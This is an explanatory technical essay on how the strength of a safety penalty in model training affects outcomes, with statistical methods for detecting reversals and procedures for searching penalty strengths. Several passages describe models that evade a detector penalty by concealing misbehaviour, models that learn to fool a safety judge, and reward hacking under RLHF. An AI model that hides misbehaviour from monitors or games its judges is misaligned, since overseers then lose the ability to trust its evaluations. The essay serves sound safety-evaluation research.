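Wagener and colleagues varied the penalty, using eight seeds, on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running forward and has to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. With both intervention rules they tried, a heavier penalty made the trained robot safer and lowered its return. It also made the robot learn safe behaviour sooner. But in the lava grid that Nangue Tasse and colleagues used, large penalties slowed training, perhaps because those agents had no backup and had to discover a safe route themselves.

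Any penalty above zero produced safe behaviour under a rule that planned 16 steps ahead, but a rule that checked only the next step needed a fairly large penalty. Wagener and colleagues suspect that the second rule sometimes stepped in too late, when every available action would trigger it. An agent may then benefit from entering such a trap. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 immediately and a penalty of λ after T steps, and each step of delay multiplies the penalty's weight by 0.99. Entering the trap is worthwhile if λ is below 1/0.99ᵀ, which is about 2.7 for a delay of 100 steps and 152 for 500. Raising λ far enough would remove the incentive, but Wagener and colleagues warn that very large penalties can make learning unstable.

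### What the successful cases have in common

A penalty does not have to measure harm for a heavier one to keep helping. The KL penalty does not measure harm, and it worked very well. A heavier penalty on a direct measure of harm can also help. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), a language model trained with a fixed λ of 30 on a learned harm score gave only responses that scored as safe, although they became much less helpful. When λ varied between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreaks remained unsafe.

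A direct measure is not sufficient either. *TherapyGym* (2026) penalises therapy chatbots for safety violations. Setting the penalty weight λ to 0.1 cut the violation rate from 0.43 to 0.13, but values of 0.2 and 1.0 often destabilised training. *TherapyGym* reports that the heavier penalties drove rewards negative and restricted exploration. The negative rewards themselves are unlikely to be the cause, because the training algorithm, GRPO, uses only differences in reward between answers. More likely, differences in safety outweighed differences in therapeutic skill.

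Whether there is a safe fallback explains more of the cases. Developers can check for one by asking what a model would do if λ were infinite. Under a KL penalty, it would behave like the original model. Wagener's robot would never need its backup. Gradient ascent has no such endpoint, and under a detector penalty the endpoint may be a model that conceals its misbehaviour. A fallback's safety also depends on the model that supplies it, and Lu and colleagues note that their method cannot make an unsafe model safe.

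Some penalties fail at every strength tested, even though an infinite λ would preserve the original model's safe behaviour. One example is LDIFS, which Kaczér and colleagues also tried. It penalises changes in the model's internal representations, but misalignment after training on the legal data stayed between 25.3% and 26.9% as λ rose from 0.01 to 1. Either these values were too small to restrain the model, or it became misaligned in ways that barely increased the penalty. Recording the penalty during training would help to distinguish these explanations.

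Experiments by Lu and colleagues make evasion plausible. They trained a model on harmful examples while tightly limiting how far its parameters could move. Between steps 60 and 600, the distance from the original model barely changed (0.90 to 0.88), but harmful answers rose from 8% to 73%. Limiting changes in internal representations failed similarly. When they moved their own penalty from the final layer to earlier ones, harmfulness stayed above 50% every time, apparently because the later layers could rebuild the harmful answer. With the penalty on layer 2, harmfulness was 76.8%, compared with 67.8% with no penalty, but this was a single run, so it can't show that the penalty caused the increase.

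Two further cases show that a fallback does not guarantee steady improvement. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) uses a penalty to preserve refusals during fine-tuning and tests strengths from 0.05 to 1. A strength of around 0.25 preserved refusals best, and the paper reports that the model was over-constrained from 0.5 upwards. In *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026), a filter blocks actions with a high predicted risk, while a separate penalty discourages them during training. Safety cost did not fall steadily as the penalty rose, which the paper attributes to the filter acting regardless of the penalty's strength.

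Moderate gradients probably help too. The KL penalty and the squared distance both have zero slope at their minimum, where training begins, so even λ = 200 has no effect until the model starts to drift. This may be why Lu and colleagues had no trouble with such a large value while *TherapyGym* had problems at 0.2, though the two values are not directly comparable because the penalties have different units. But avoiding large gradients does not guarantee improvement. The multipliers in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* involve no gradients, and larger ones still did not always lower the violation rate.

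A penalty may also work better when the evaluation resembles the data the penalty is applied to. In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small model on problems about greatest common divisors. The users in the data were always right, and the model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. Safety examples about greatest common divisors prevented this on new problems of the same kind, but examples about other subjects, such as capital cities, did not. With six seeds, though, the confidence intervals were wide.

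Kaczér and colleagues got good results without such a close match. They computed the KL penalty on bad legal or medical advice and tested the model on general questions. Lu and colleagues found that a single harmful prompt was enough to reduce harmful answers to about 6% on 1,000 others. They measured an average distance inside the model of about 2.5 between that prompt and other harmful prompts, compared with 6.8 for harmless ones. Similarity within the model may therefore matter more than similarity of topic. An evaluation that closely matches the penalty may also fail to detect a model that has learned to evade the penalty.

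### How common are reversals?

Nobody knows how common reversals are, because developers usually run sweeps to find a good setting rather than to find where a method fails. *Panacea* (2025) protects a fine-tuned model by adding a change to its parameters that raises its loss on harmful data. As the strength λ rose from 0.0001 to 0.001 and then 0.01, the harmful score fell from 22.5 to 20.1 and then 5.3. Accuracy on mathematics problems at the same settings was 16.8%, 16.7% and 8.7%. Stopping there made practical sense because the last increase nearly halved accuracy, but the sweep would have missed any reversal at higher strengths.

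Other sweeps measure safety too early in training. *SafeCap* (2026) trained models that answer questions about images and found that a stronger risk penalty made safety improve faster. It compared the settings at an early checkpoint, before the reward had converged, so the result doesn't show whether the finished models were safer. Developers may also discard unstable runs without measuring their safety. Instability was a good reason for *TherapyGym* to reject the higher penalties, but it does not by itself show whether violations rose.

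Selective reporting can push the apparent frequency in the other direction, because a surprising reversal is more likely to attract attention than an ordinary trade-off. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 methods have a reversal at some strength, but the sweeps for 70 of them stop before reaching it. If researchers publish the 30 visible reversals and 200 of the other sweeps, 13% of published sweeps show a reversal. If 90 sweeps stop early instead of 70, the published share is about 5%. The true frequency is 10% in both cases, but readers can't recover it from the published work without knowing how often sweeps stop early and how often results go unpublished.

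Noise also inflates the count of reversals. If five penalty strengths are equally safe and a developer trains one model at each, random variation will put the five results in order of improving safety in only one sweep out of 120 on average (ignoring ties). Counting every small rise as a reversal would therefore make reversals seem almost universal.

For a fair count, researchers would choose a sample of methods, the range of λ, and how large a rise counts as a reversal before seeing any results. The range would extend well beyond the recommended value, perhaps until the model is no longer useful. They would train several seeds at each strength and publish every run, including those that collapse. They would need to measure safety with a test separate from the training penalty, and also test usefulness to see whether a model had become safe only by ceasing to work.

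Spoor and colleagues' sweeps come close to this design for simulated control tasks. A similar design is feasible for small language models. Kaczér and colleagues estimate that 100 fine-tuning runs on a 7-billion-parameter model take about 80 hours on a single processor. Repeating their KL sweep with ten seeds would take 200 runs, or about 160 hours, plus evaluation time.

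## How can one tell a real reversal from noise, and find its cause?

Suppose a model trained at λ = 1 gives harmful answers to 5% of test prompts and a model trained at λ = 2 to 8%. With 200 prompts, that is 10 harmful answers against 16. The standard error, which measures how much a result typically varies by chance, is

√(0.05 × 0.95/200 + 0.08 × 0.92/200) ≈ 2.5 percentage points

so the gap is only about 1.2 standard errors. If the two models were equally safe, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 22% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs roughly 1,050 prompts per setting.

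Detecting a change in a rarer harm takes far more prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that telling a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5% takes about 3,700 prompts per model, even with a test that looks for a change in only one direction. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, which gives a 22.6% chance of detecting the difference. Prompts written from the same template also provide less information than independent ones. If 1,050 prompts are in groups of ten that share a template, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 550 independent prompts.

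Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual formula gives error bars that are too narrow for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) measured refusal on only ten prompts, so a rate of 50% had a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 76%.

Testing both models on the same prompts makes the comparison more sensitive if the analysis pairs the results by prompt. Suppose the 10 prompts that broke the first model are all among the 16 that broke the second. Six prompts changed outcome, all in the same direction, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If the two sets of prompts don't overlap at all, 26 prompts changed outcome, 16 in one direction and 10 in the other. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 33% of the time.

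Averaging several answers to each prompt helps too. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four models 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, a setting that controls how varied the answers are. Depending on the model, the verdict varied across these combinations for 18% to 28% of prompts. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) estimates that pairing and averaging together reduce the smallest detectable difference between typical models on a 164-question coding test from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

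### Variation between training runs

These methods can establish that one finished model is less safe than another, but a claim about λ must also account for differences between runs with the same λ. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned each model five times, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%, partly because generating the answers also involved randomness.

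The spread can also differ from one setting to another. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained image generators on two versions of a dataset, with five seeds each. The training seed accounted for 55% of the variance in the rate of unsafe images with one version and 6% with the other. Results for Peng and colleagues' car controllers also varied much more at the highest penalty strength, so the spread measured at one λ may not hold at others.

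Suppose that runs at the same λ have true harm rates with a standard deviation of 2 points. With one run per setting and 1,050 prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so the gap between 5% and 8% could again easily be noise. Detecting it with 80% power takes about eight runs per setting. Measuring every model's harm rate perfectly would only reduce that to seven, so past a certain point adding seeds helps much more than adding prompts.

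Most sweeps start from a single base model, and a reversal there may not carry over to another. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave the same kind of safety training to 75 base models, twice each. Two copies of the same base model broke on nearly the same jailbreaks (a correlation of 0.984). When the base models came from separate training runs on the same data, the correlation fell to 0.811. The base model accounted for 32% of the variance in how often the models broke overall, the order of the safety training examples for 19%, and the choice of pretraining data for the rest. The close match between copies supports comparing prompts within a sweep, but a developer making a general claim about a method has to repeat the sweep on other base models.

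### The bias from picking the best setting

Comparing only the best and worst of many results exaggerates differences. Suppose ten values of λ all give a true harm rate of 6.5%, and the developer tests each model on 200 prompts. On average, the lowest measured harm rate will be about 3.8% and the highest about 9.2%. If the highest rate happens to come from a larger λ than the lowest, the sweep will seem to contain a large reversal.

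This bias is strongest when the settings are nearly tied. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on choosing between options in randomised experiments, finds that it grows with noise and shrinks with larger samples or a clear winner. It therefore cannot explain the fall from about 25% misaligned answers to almost none in Kaczér and colleagues' sweep, but it could affect the choice between λ = 0.3 and λ = 1.

Picking the training setting with the best validation score can also lead developers to a worse one. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed large collections of searches that used this method in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*. In about 10% of cases, the chosen setting did worse on new data than the default or the first one tried.

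The remedy is to use one set of data to choose which results to examine and another to measure them. To measure how often each model failed on its weakest prompts, Chang and colleagues used half of the model's answers to find those prompts and the other half to calculate the failure rate. Similarly, a developer can take the two values of λ with the largest apparent reversal between them, retrain a model at each value with new seeds, and test both models on new prompts.

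### Testing for a U-shape

When harm falls and then rises as λ increases, the curve is U-shaped. Researchers often test for this by fitting a quadratic, which adds a squared term to a straight line, and checking whether the squared term is statistically significant. In this invented sweep, harm never rises, but a quadratic fitted to the logarithm of λ does:

| λ | Harmful answers | Fitted quadratic |
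|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 38.5% |
| 2 | 20% | 22.4% |
| 4 | 10% | 10.8% |
| 8 | 5% | 3.8% |
| 16 | 3% | 1.3% |
| 32 | 2% | 3.3% |

The squared term is significant (p < 0.01), and the fitted curve reaches its lowest point near λ = 16. But a quadratic has no flat section, so after matching the steep fall at low λ, it can level off only by turning upward, which produces the apparent rise at high λ.

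*Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017) proposes a test that avoids this. It fits one straight line to the low values and another to the high values, and finds a U-shape only if the slopes have opposite signs and each is significant on its own. In the version that RDocumentation describes, the software first fits a flexible curve and finds its most extreme point away from the ends. It then moves the dividing point to strengthen the weaker line, even though this weakens the stronger one. Simonsohn calls this the Robin Hood procedure. In the table above, both lines would slope downward wherever the division fell, so the test would find no reversal.

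The two lines must not be forced to meet, because each has to estimate the average slope in its own range. If they had to join, data on one side could tilt the line on the other. The test also needs standard errors that allow for different amounts of noise on the two sides. Without them, it gave false positives about 20% of the time in one example. Sweeps over λ risk the same problem because results often become more variable at high λ.

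Some published U-shapes are spurious. Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, reanalysed a study which reported that workers were most creative with moderate use of AI. The fitted quadratic declined at high levels of use mainly because creativity rose steeply with use among people who hardly used AI, and the two-lines test found no significant U-shape (p = 0.81). *Questions about statistical claims in paper from recent Nobel prize winners* (2025) similarly argues that the data points in a well-known 2005 economics article look more like a flattening curve than an inverted U.

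The two-lines test needs many training runs, because each trained model counts as one data point however many prompts the evaluator uses. Pan's CIFAR-100 sweep has only three single runs beyond the peak, too few to test the slope there. The test can also miss a narrow reversal between two long stretches of improvement, because it averages the slope on each side. In both cases, retraining two settings with several new seeds is a better use of computing time.

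### Faults in the measurement

More seeds and prompts don't help if the evaluator measures the wrong thing. A common mistake is counting incoherent answers as safe. Suppose all of a model's answers are coherent at λ = 1 and 20% of them are harmful. At λ = 10, 60% of the answers are incoherent and 10% are coherent but harmful. The overall harm rate has halved, but the rate among coherent answers has risen from 20% to 25%.

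Incoherent text can also create a false reversal. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) strongly disrupted the internal features of language models, and an automatic judge labelled some of the resulting incoherent text unsafe. The paper therefore counts an answer as a successful attack only if it is both unsafe and coherent.

Refusal and safety also need separate measurements. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that a refusal detector and a safety judge disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 answers to harmful prompts. In 92% of those cases, the answer contained no recognisable refusal but the judge rated it safe. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a judge meant to detect successful jailbreaks also flagged 61% to 70% of answers to harmless prompts, because it was detecting anything that was not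 a refusal. Another judge there mistook answers that merely repeated the prompt for refusals. Running every judge on harmless prompts and reading a sample of the answers would expose both faults.

If the same judge supplies the penalty and the final score, a model that has learned to fool it will look safe. Elazar and Goldberg found this problem by training a fresh classifier. A second judge helps but may make the same mistakes as the first, so people should label some answers too. In Chang and colleagues' study, two authors labeled 1,200 answers without knowing which model had written them or what the judge had decided. The difference between models was still there with human labels, but it was smaller (0.156 in correlation, against 0.203 with the judge). Evaluators also have to keep the same judge throughout a sweep. When Larsen changed judges, the share of prompts with inconsistent verdicts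 for one model fell from 32% to 27.3%.

An average can improve while the worst harms increase. Suppose a test has 900 prompts about minor harms and 100 about severe ones. Raising λ cuts the rate of harmful answers from 10% to 4% on the minor prompts but raises it from 2% to 20% on the severe ones. The overall rate still falls, from 9.2% to 5.6%. Real averages can also hide large differences between categories. In Larsen's experiments, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 5.9% of harmful requests overall but with 45.9% of copyright-related ones. Reporting each category separately makes such reversals visible, though each category then needs enough prompts of its own.

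### Comparing models at the same amount of forgetting

Relearning tests on unlearned models favour methods that remove less knowledge, because their models have less to regain. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) shows how to correct for this. The paper tests MCU, a modified version of an existing method, for removing hazardous knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B. MCU changes the model's internal representation mainly in directions where it normally varies little, and relearning reverses these changes more slowly.

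Each unlearned model was retrained on 80% of the forgotten questions and tested on the other 20%. For cybersecurity, accuracy rose from 20.2% to 37.2% with the existing method (17.0 points) and from 25.9% to 31.6% with MCU (5.7 points). But MCU had forgotten less before retraining, and its higher starting accuracy accounts for half of the 11.3-point difference between those gains.

They then saved both models after every pass through the data, ran the relearning test on every saved copy, and compared copies that had forgotten almost the same amount:

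| Subject | Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Existing method | 23.6% | 38.9% |
| Cybersecurity | With MCU | 23.9% | 32.6% |
| Biology | Existing method | 23.2% | 29.6% |
| Biology | With MCU | 22.8% | 25.4% |

MCU's advantage in points regained shrinks from 11.3 to 6.6 for cybersecurity. Matching removes the bias from unequal starting points but not sampling error. The held-out fifth contains only about 41 questions for cybersecurity and about 29 for biology, so the agreement between the two subjects is more persuasive than either result alone.

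The same approach works for a sweep of λ. Suppose a model trained at λ = 1 reaches 30% accuracy on the forget set after 400 steps, and one trained at λ = 4 reaches it after 100. If the second model relearns faster from that point, the larger λ produced shallower forgetting. If both relearn equally fast, the larger λ only made unlearning faster, and any difference between the finished models comes from how far unlearning went in each.

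The ranking of two methods can depend on what the evaluator holds equal. In one comparison by Luo and colleagues, a method that altered a few features in one layer seemed more efficient than one that altered every layer when both changed the model by the same total amount. The ranking reversed when they restricted both methods to the same layer.

### Finding the cause

If a reversal persists with new seeds and new prompts, and errors by the judge don't explain it, the developer can look for its cause. This requires measuring four things at both values of λ: the task loss, the training penalty, the target metric according to a fresh evaluator, and performance on unrelated tasks.

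| Sign at the higher λ | First suspect | Also possible | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training penalty rises | The optimiser fell short | The setting changed how the penalty is computed | Score both models with the same penalty, then retrain with a smaller step size |
| The training penalty falls but a fresh evaluator finds more harm | Evasion | Poor generalisation | Run the fresh evaluator on the training prompts |
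| The metric passes its reference value | Overshoot | Damage | Test unrelated abilities on the saved copy closest to the reference |
| Unrelated abilities fall too | Damage | Unstable training | Retrain with a smaller step size until the penalty reaches the same value |

The optimiser can fail even when the penalty has fallen, and the developer can check for this without further training. For the models trained at the lower and higher λ, the developer computes the task loss plus the higher λ times the penalty. If the lower-λ model has the smaller total, the optimiser did not minimise the higher-λ objective. The developer can then start a new run at the higher λ from the lower-λ model, with a smaller step size and more steps. If the reversal disappears, the optimiser probably caused it.

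To tell evasion from poor generalisation, one has to test the model on its training data. If a fresh evaluator finds harm on training prompts where the penalty is low, that points to evasion. If those prompts are clean and only new ones produce harm, the model has failed to generalise. By this test, the collapse of one-step adversarial training is evasion, because a stronger attack defeats the model on its training images as well as on new ones. Both can occur together, so fixing one may remove only part of the reversal.

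Overshoot and damage often occur together in unlearning, but the couch experiment shows that either can occur without much of the other. The method with a teacher trained on dissimilar images overshot but did little damage to the retained couches, so stopping earlier would probably help. Gradient ascent damaged the retained couches without reaching the reference. Stopping it earlier would leave even more of the deleted data's influence, so the developer needs a different method.

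Either the penalty itself or unstable training can ruin a model's general abilities, and the damage can look the same. If a slower run reaches the same penalty value with those abilities intact, instability caused the damage. If the abilities fall just as far, the penalty probably can't get that low without destroying something they depend on.

All these signs are only circumstantial until the developer fixes the suspected cause and trains both settings again with several seeds.

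## How should the penalty strength be searched?

If a heavier penalty always moved a model closer to its target, bisection would be the natural way to find the right strength. The developer finds one strength that is too weak and one that is too strong, trains a model at the midpoint, discards the half of the range that cannot contain the answer, and repeats. Ramirez and colleagues used bisection to find a penalty that would leave about 50% of the connections active in a network that classifies handwritten digits. They took midpoints on a logarithmic scale and needed seven training runs to get within one percentage point of that target.

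Suppose another developer uses the same search to bring a chatbot's rate of harmful answers down to 5%. The rate is 20% at λ = 0.001 and falls to 3% at λ = 0.01. At higher λ it climbs to 14%, then drops again near λ = 1 only because the model has started to refuse almost everything.

| Run | λ | Active connections (real) | λ | Harmful answers (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% | 0.001 | 20% |
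| 2 | 1 | 25.3% | 1 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% | 0.032 | 9% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% | 0.178 | 14% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% | 0.422 | 10% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% | 0.649 | 7% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% | 0.806 | 5% |

The chatbot search goes wrong at the third run. The rate is above 5%, so the developer concludes that the penalty is too weak and discards every λ below 0.032, including the good region around 0.01. The search then finds a model that meets the target but is nearly useless.

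If harm kept rising up to λ = 1, the first two runs would both miss the target, which should be a warning. But a developer who still believed the penalty was too weak would extend the range to 10 or 100, even further from the good region.

Bisection worked for the digit network because the share of active connections is itself the training penalty. The theorem for perfect training gives no guarantee about a target metric such as the rate of harmful answers. Golden-section search, a standard method for finding the minimum of a curve that has only one dip, would find the good region in this example. But like bisection, it discards part of the range after each comparison, so one noisy result can permanently exclude the best strengths.

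### A procedure that keeps the whole range

A grid discards nothing, but it costs more. At Kaczér and colleagues' rate of about 80 hours per 100 fine-tuning runs, each step would take roughly this long:

| Step | Runs | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Put the two terms on comparable scales | At most one short run | Under 1 |
| 2. Train one model at each of ten strengths, including zero | 10 | 8 |
| 3. Try two more learning rates at the three highest strengths | 6 | 5 |
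| 4. Train five more seeds at the four strengths around the turn | 20 | 16 |
| 5. Try three strengths in between, with five seeds each | 15 | 12 |
| 6. Retrain the chosen strength and its closest rival with eight new seeds each, and use new tests | 16 | 13 |

That comes to 67 runs and about 54 hours, plus evaluation, compared with under 6 hours for a seven-run bisection. A developer who has compute for only 20 runs should probably keep the coarse grid and use the other ten for seeds near the turn.

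A developer can hardly judge whether a value of λ is large or small without knowing the sizes of the task loss and penalty gradients. If the task loss gradient has a norm of 2 and the penalty gradient has a norm of 0.01, the two terms have equal influence at λ = 200, which is outside a grid from 0.01 to 100.

*LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) tests this kind of scaling on image models with two penalties, whose tuned weights were 20 and 0.045. When one training setting changed from 256 to 64, a weight tuned at 256 acted about 15 times as strongly. Rescaling the weights to preserve the ratios between the slopes gave values within 4% of the tuned ones. The experiment measured accuracy, not safety, but the calculation is the same for any penalty. A KL penalty's slope starts at zero, so the developer has to measure it after a short run without the penalty.

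A reasonable coarse grid of multiples is 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100, where 1 is the strength at which the terms have equal influence. The run at zero lets a developer notice if every penalised model is less safe than an unpenalised one. The grid should also continue for at least two points past the apparent best value. If Nguyen and colleagues had ended their sweep at C = 30, they would have seen only improvement.

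Logarithmic spacing doesn't suit every penalty. In Nguyen and colleagues' method, raising C from 30 to 40 multiplies the starting weight on a pair of answers by about 160,000. Evenly spaced values that are closer together than theirs would make more sense for this method.

**Learning rates at high strengths.** Heavy penalties often need smaller steps and longer training. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* measured this with an agent that had to explore a grid world as evenly as possible within a safety limit:

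| Penalty strength | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs until training converged | 2,200 | 2,800 | 3,500 | 5,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |

Violations fell steadily as the penalty grew, at both step sizes tested, and the penalty barely reduced exploration once the agent met the limit. But a developer who stopped every run after 5,000 epochs would have ended the runs with the two largest penalties before they finished training, and might have wrongly concluded that a stronger penalty increases violations.

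The learning rate is there to minimise the training objective, so the developer should choose the one that gives the lowest L + λP, not the one with the best safety score. This also avoids using up the safety tests on a decision that can be made without them.

**Seeds and refinement.** One run per strength can show roughly where the curve turns but can't establish that it does, so the fourth step adds seeds there. The fifth step is to search between the grid points, because results can change a lot from one to the next. In another experiment, Ramirez and colleagues wanted a classifier to assign an average probability of 70% to one class. They tried 20 values of the penalty, including zero, with each non-zero value about 2.15 times the one before. At a strength of 1, the probability was 54% and accuracy was 99.5%. At the next value, 2.15, the probability was 75% and accuracy had dropped to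 74%. None of the 20 values met the target, although the researchers acknowledge that a finer sweep might find one that does.

In its comparison, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* similarly skipped every λ between 10 and 30, where the best compromise between safety and helpfulness may lie.

Retesting the chosen penalty strength with new seeds and new prompts corrects for the bias of having picked it because it scored best. If its advantage disappears, the developer should report that and keep the simpler or more useful setting, since going back to the runner-up would restart the selection and require another set of tests.

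### Choosing a plateau over a peak

The strength with the lowest measured harm isn't always the best choice. Suppose a sweep gives these results:

| λ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 9% | 5% | 4% | 5% | 2% | 14% |

The lowest harm rate is 2%, at λ = 16, but doubling λ raises it to 14%. At λ = 4, doubling or halving λ changes the rate by only one percentage point. The 2% is also more likely to be a lucky result, because the neighbouring results don't support it. A simple rule is to score each strength by the worst rate among it and its two neighbours, which gives 5% for λ = 4 and 14% for λ = 16.

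The width of the plateau matters because new data, a different batch size or a longer run can all change the penalty's effective strength even when λ stays the same. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, multiplying either weight by anything from a quarter to four changed accuracy by at most one point, so a moderate shift would have little effect. Nguyen and colleagues' method is much more sensitive, since raising C by a third eliminated the benefit.

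A peak may still be worth choosing if it appears again in the confirmation runs and the developer can hold everything else fixed, which is easier for a model trained once than for one retrained every month.

### Written selection rules

Developers can justify almost any setting if they decide how to choose it only after seeing the results. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, from November 2026, instead fixes two rules for choosing its multiplier. The multiplier acts after training, so testing eight values from 0.3 to 1,000 required no retraining. The sweep used training tasks, and the final evaluation used different ones.

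The first rule sets the upper bound at the largest tested value up to which the average return stays above 75% of the return with no multiplier. The second rule picks a fixed multiplier within that bound. It excludes values whose return is clearly below the return with no multiplier, judged by a band of two standard errors, and takes the remaining value with the fewest violations.

| Task | Upper bound | Chosen multiplier |
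|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom (finding a hidden goal in a grid) | 1 | 0.3 |
| PointGoal (steering a simple robot to a goal) | 30 | 1 |
| CarGoal (steering a car to a goal) | 10 | 0.3 |
| HalfCheetah (running within a speed limit) | 10 | 0.3 |
| Ant (the same, with four legs) | 30 | 10 |

The upper bounds differ by a factor of 30, so a single multiplier for every task would have been a poor choice. In three of the five tasks, the chosen value was 0.3, the lowest in the grid above zero. In CarGoal, even 0.3 failed the second rule and was chosen only because it came closest to passing. Adding 0.03 and 0.1 to the grid might have led to a better choice.

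The second rule is also awkward because the band gets wider with fewer test episodes, so a multiplier that seriously reduces the return is more likely to pass. For a system where safety comes first, a developer could instead accept only strengths for which the upper end of the confidence interval for harm is below a fixed limit, and choose the most useful of those. With little data, hardly any strength would pass, which seems appropriate for such a system.

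### Raising the penalty during training

A developer can also start with a light penalty and raise it during the run. If λ ends at 10 and training then continues until it converges, the final objective is the same as with a fixed λ of 10, and only the optimiser's path differs. A schedule can therefore help when the optimiser would otherwise get stuck. For example, Andriushchenko and Flammarion prevented constant classifiers by strengthening the simulated attacker over the first five passes through the data. A schedule can't remove the advantage of evading a detector or stop an unlearning method from overshooting, because those problems remain in the final objective.

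*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) uses such a schedule for a network that predicts whether a language model's unfinished answer will become unsafe. The weight on the loss for unfinished answers rises linearly over ten epochs. The gradual increase makes sense because the network is trained on unfinished answers partly using its own predictions about later stages, which are unreliable at first.

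Lowering a penalty can help as well. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a penalty of strength β on drift from a reference model. Dividing β by the current training round's number gave notably better results than keeping it fixed. Keeping β fixed and replacing the reference model with the latest model after each round worked better still.

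With perfect training, the last two methods would have the same solution. Each round at strength β would multiply an answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. Three rounds, each with a new reference, would give a factor proportional to e^(3r/β), as would a single round at strength β/3 from the original reference. The difference in results must therefore come from imperfect training. The paper attributes it to the new reference keeping the model close to the good region it has just found, while a lighter penalty lets it drift away.

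Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, propose a penalty that grows with the danger instead of with time. Their method is called IP3O, for Incrementally Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization. If x is the estimated cost minus the permitted cost, the penalty is a fixed factor times

x when x ≥ 0, and α(e^(x/α) − 1) when x < 0

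Above the limit, the push towards safety has full strength. Below it, the push shrinks to e^(x/α) of full strength but never reaches zero. An agent 0.5 below the limit still gets 37% of the push with α = 0.5, but less than 1% with α = 0.1. Many older penalties switch off at the limit, which can make an agent oscillate around it, as happened with Peng and colleagues' car controllers.

Hazra and colleagues compared IP3O with eight other safe-learning methods and one with no safety term, on three collections of simulated robot tasks. IP3O had the lowest violations overall in two collections and came close to the best in the third. There, they set α to 0.1, and the agents earned more reward but often broke the limit. On two running robots, raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 greatly improved compliance, and raising it further added little.

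These results support a gradual penalty, but α is another strength that has to be tuned. Hazra and colleagues used a different value for each collection (0.5, 0.1 and 1.0), and some of IP3O's advantage over the other methods may come from that tuning.

### Saved checkpoints as a cheaper search

A single run at a high λ often passes through models similar to those that lower values would produce. In the one-parameter example of gradient descent, the exact minimum is at θ = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 4 and a step size of 0.1, the first three steps from θ = 1 reach θ = 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which are the exact minima for λ = 0.67, 1.5 and 2.33. Saving a checkpoint after each step would give the results for these three lower penalty strengths without extra training runs.

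With millions of parameters the match is only approximate, because some parameters respond to the penalty much sooner than others. Still, checkpoints require storage and evaluation time but no further training. The rewind step in SCRUB, an unlearning method, uses the same idea to undo an overshoot.

Choosing checkpoints separately for each penalty strength can distort a sweep. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) penalises the size of models that learn compact formulas from data. Its experiment covered 1,200 models on four datasets, at ten penalty strengths from 0 to 100. After 5,000 epochs, model size fell steadily as the penalty grew. But selecting the checkpoint with the lowest validation error from each run gave models that got bigger again at high strengths.

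Checkpoint selection caused this apparent reversal. Heavy penalties eventually made the predictions worse, so the best checkpoint came from early in the run, before the penalty had much effect. On one dataset, 16 of the 30 checkpoints selected at the highest nominal strength, 100, came from the first 500 epochs, when the penalty was still switched off. A developer who selects checkpoints should record when each one was saved and also plot the results of the final models.

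### Bayesian search and smaller models

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical curve to the results so far and uses it to choose the next setting. It can represent a U-shape, so it avoids the basic problem with bisection. But there is little direct evidence on whether it finds a good penalty strength in fewer runs than a grid. When λ is the only setting to tune, a grid of ten runs already covers the range, so Bayesian optimisation probably saves few runs. It should help more when λ, the learning rate and the length of training need tuning together, since a grid with ten values of each would take 1,000 runs.

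Bayesian search also has two drawbacks for detecting a reversal. It concentrates its runs where results look good, so it may barely test penalties stronger than the best value. Standard versions assume that results are equally noisy at every penalty strength, but safety results often vary more under heavy penalties.

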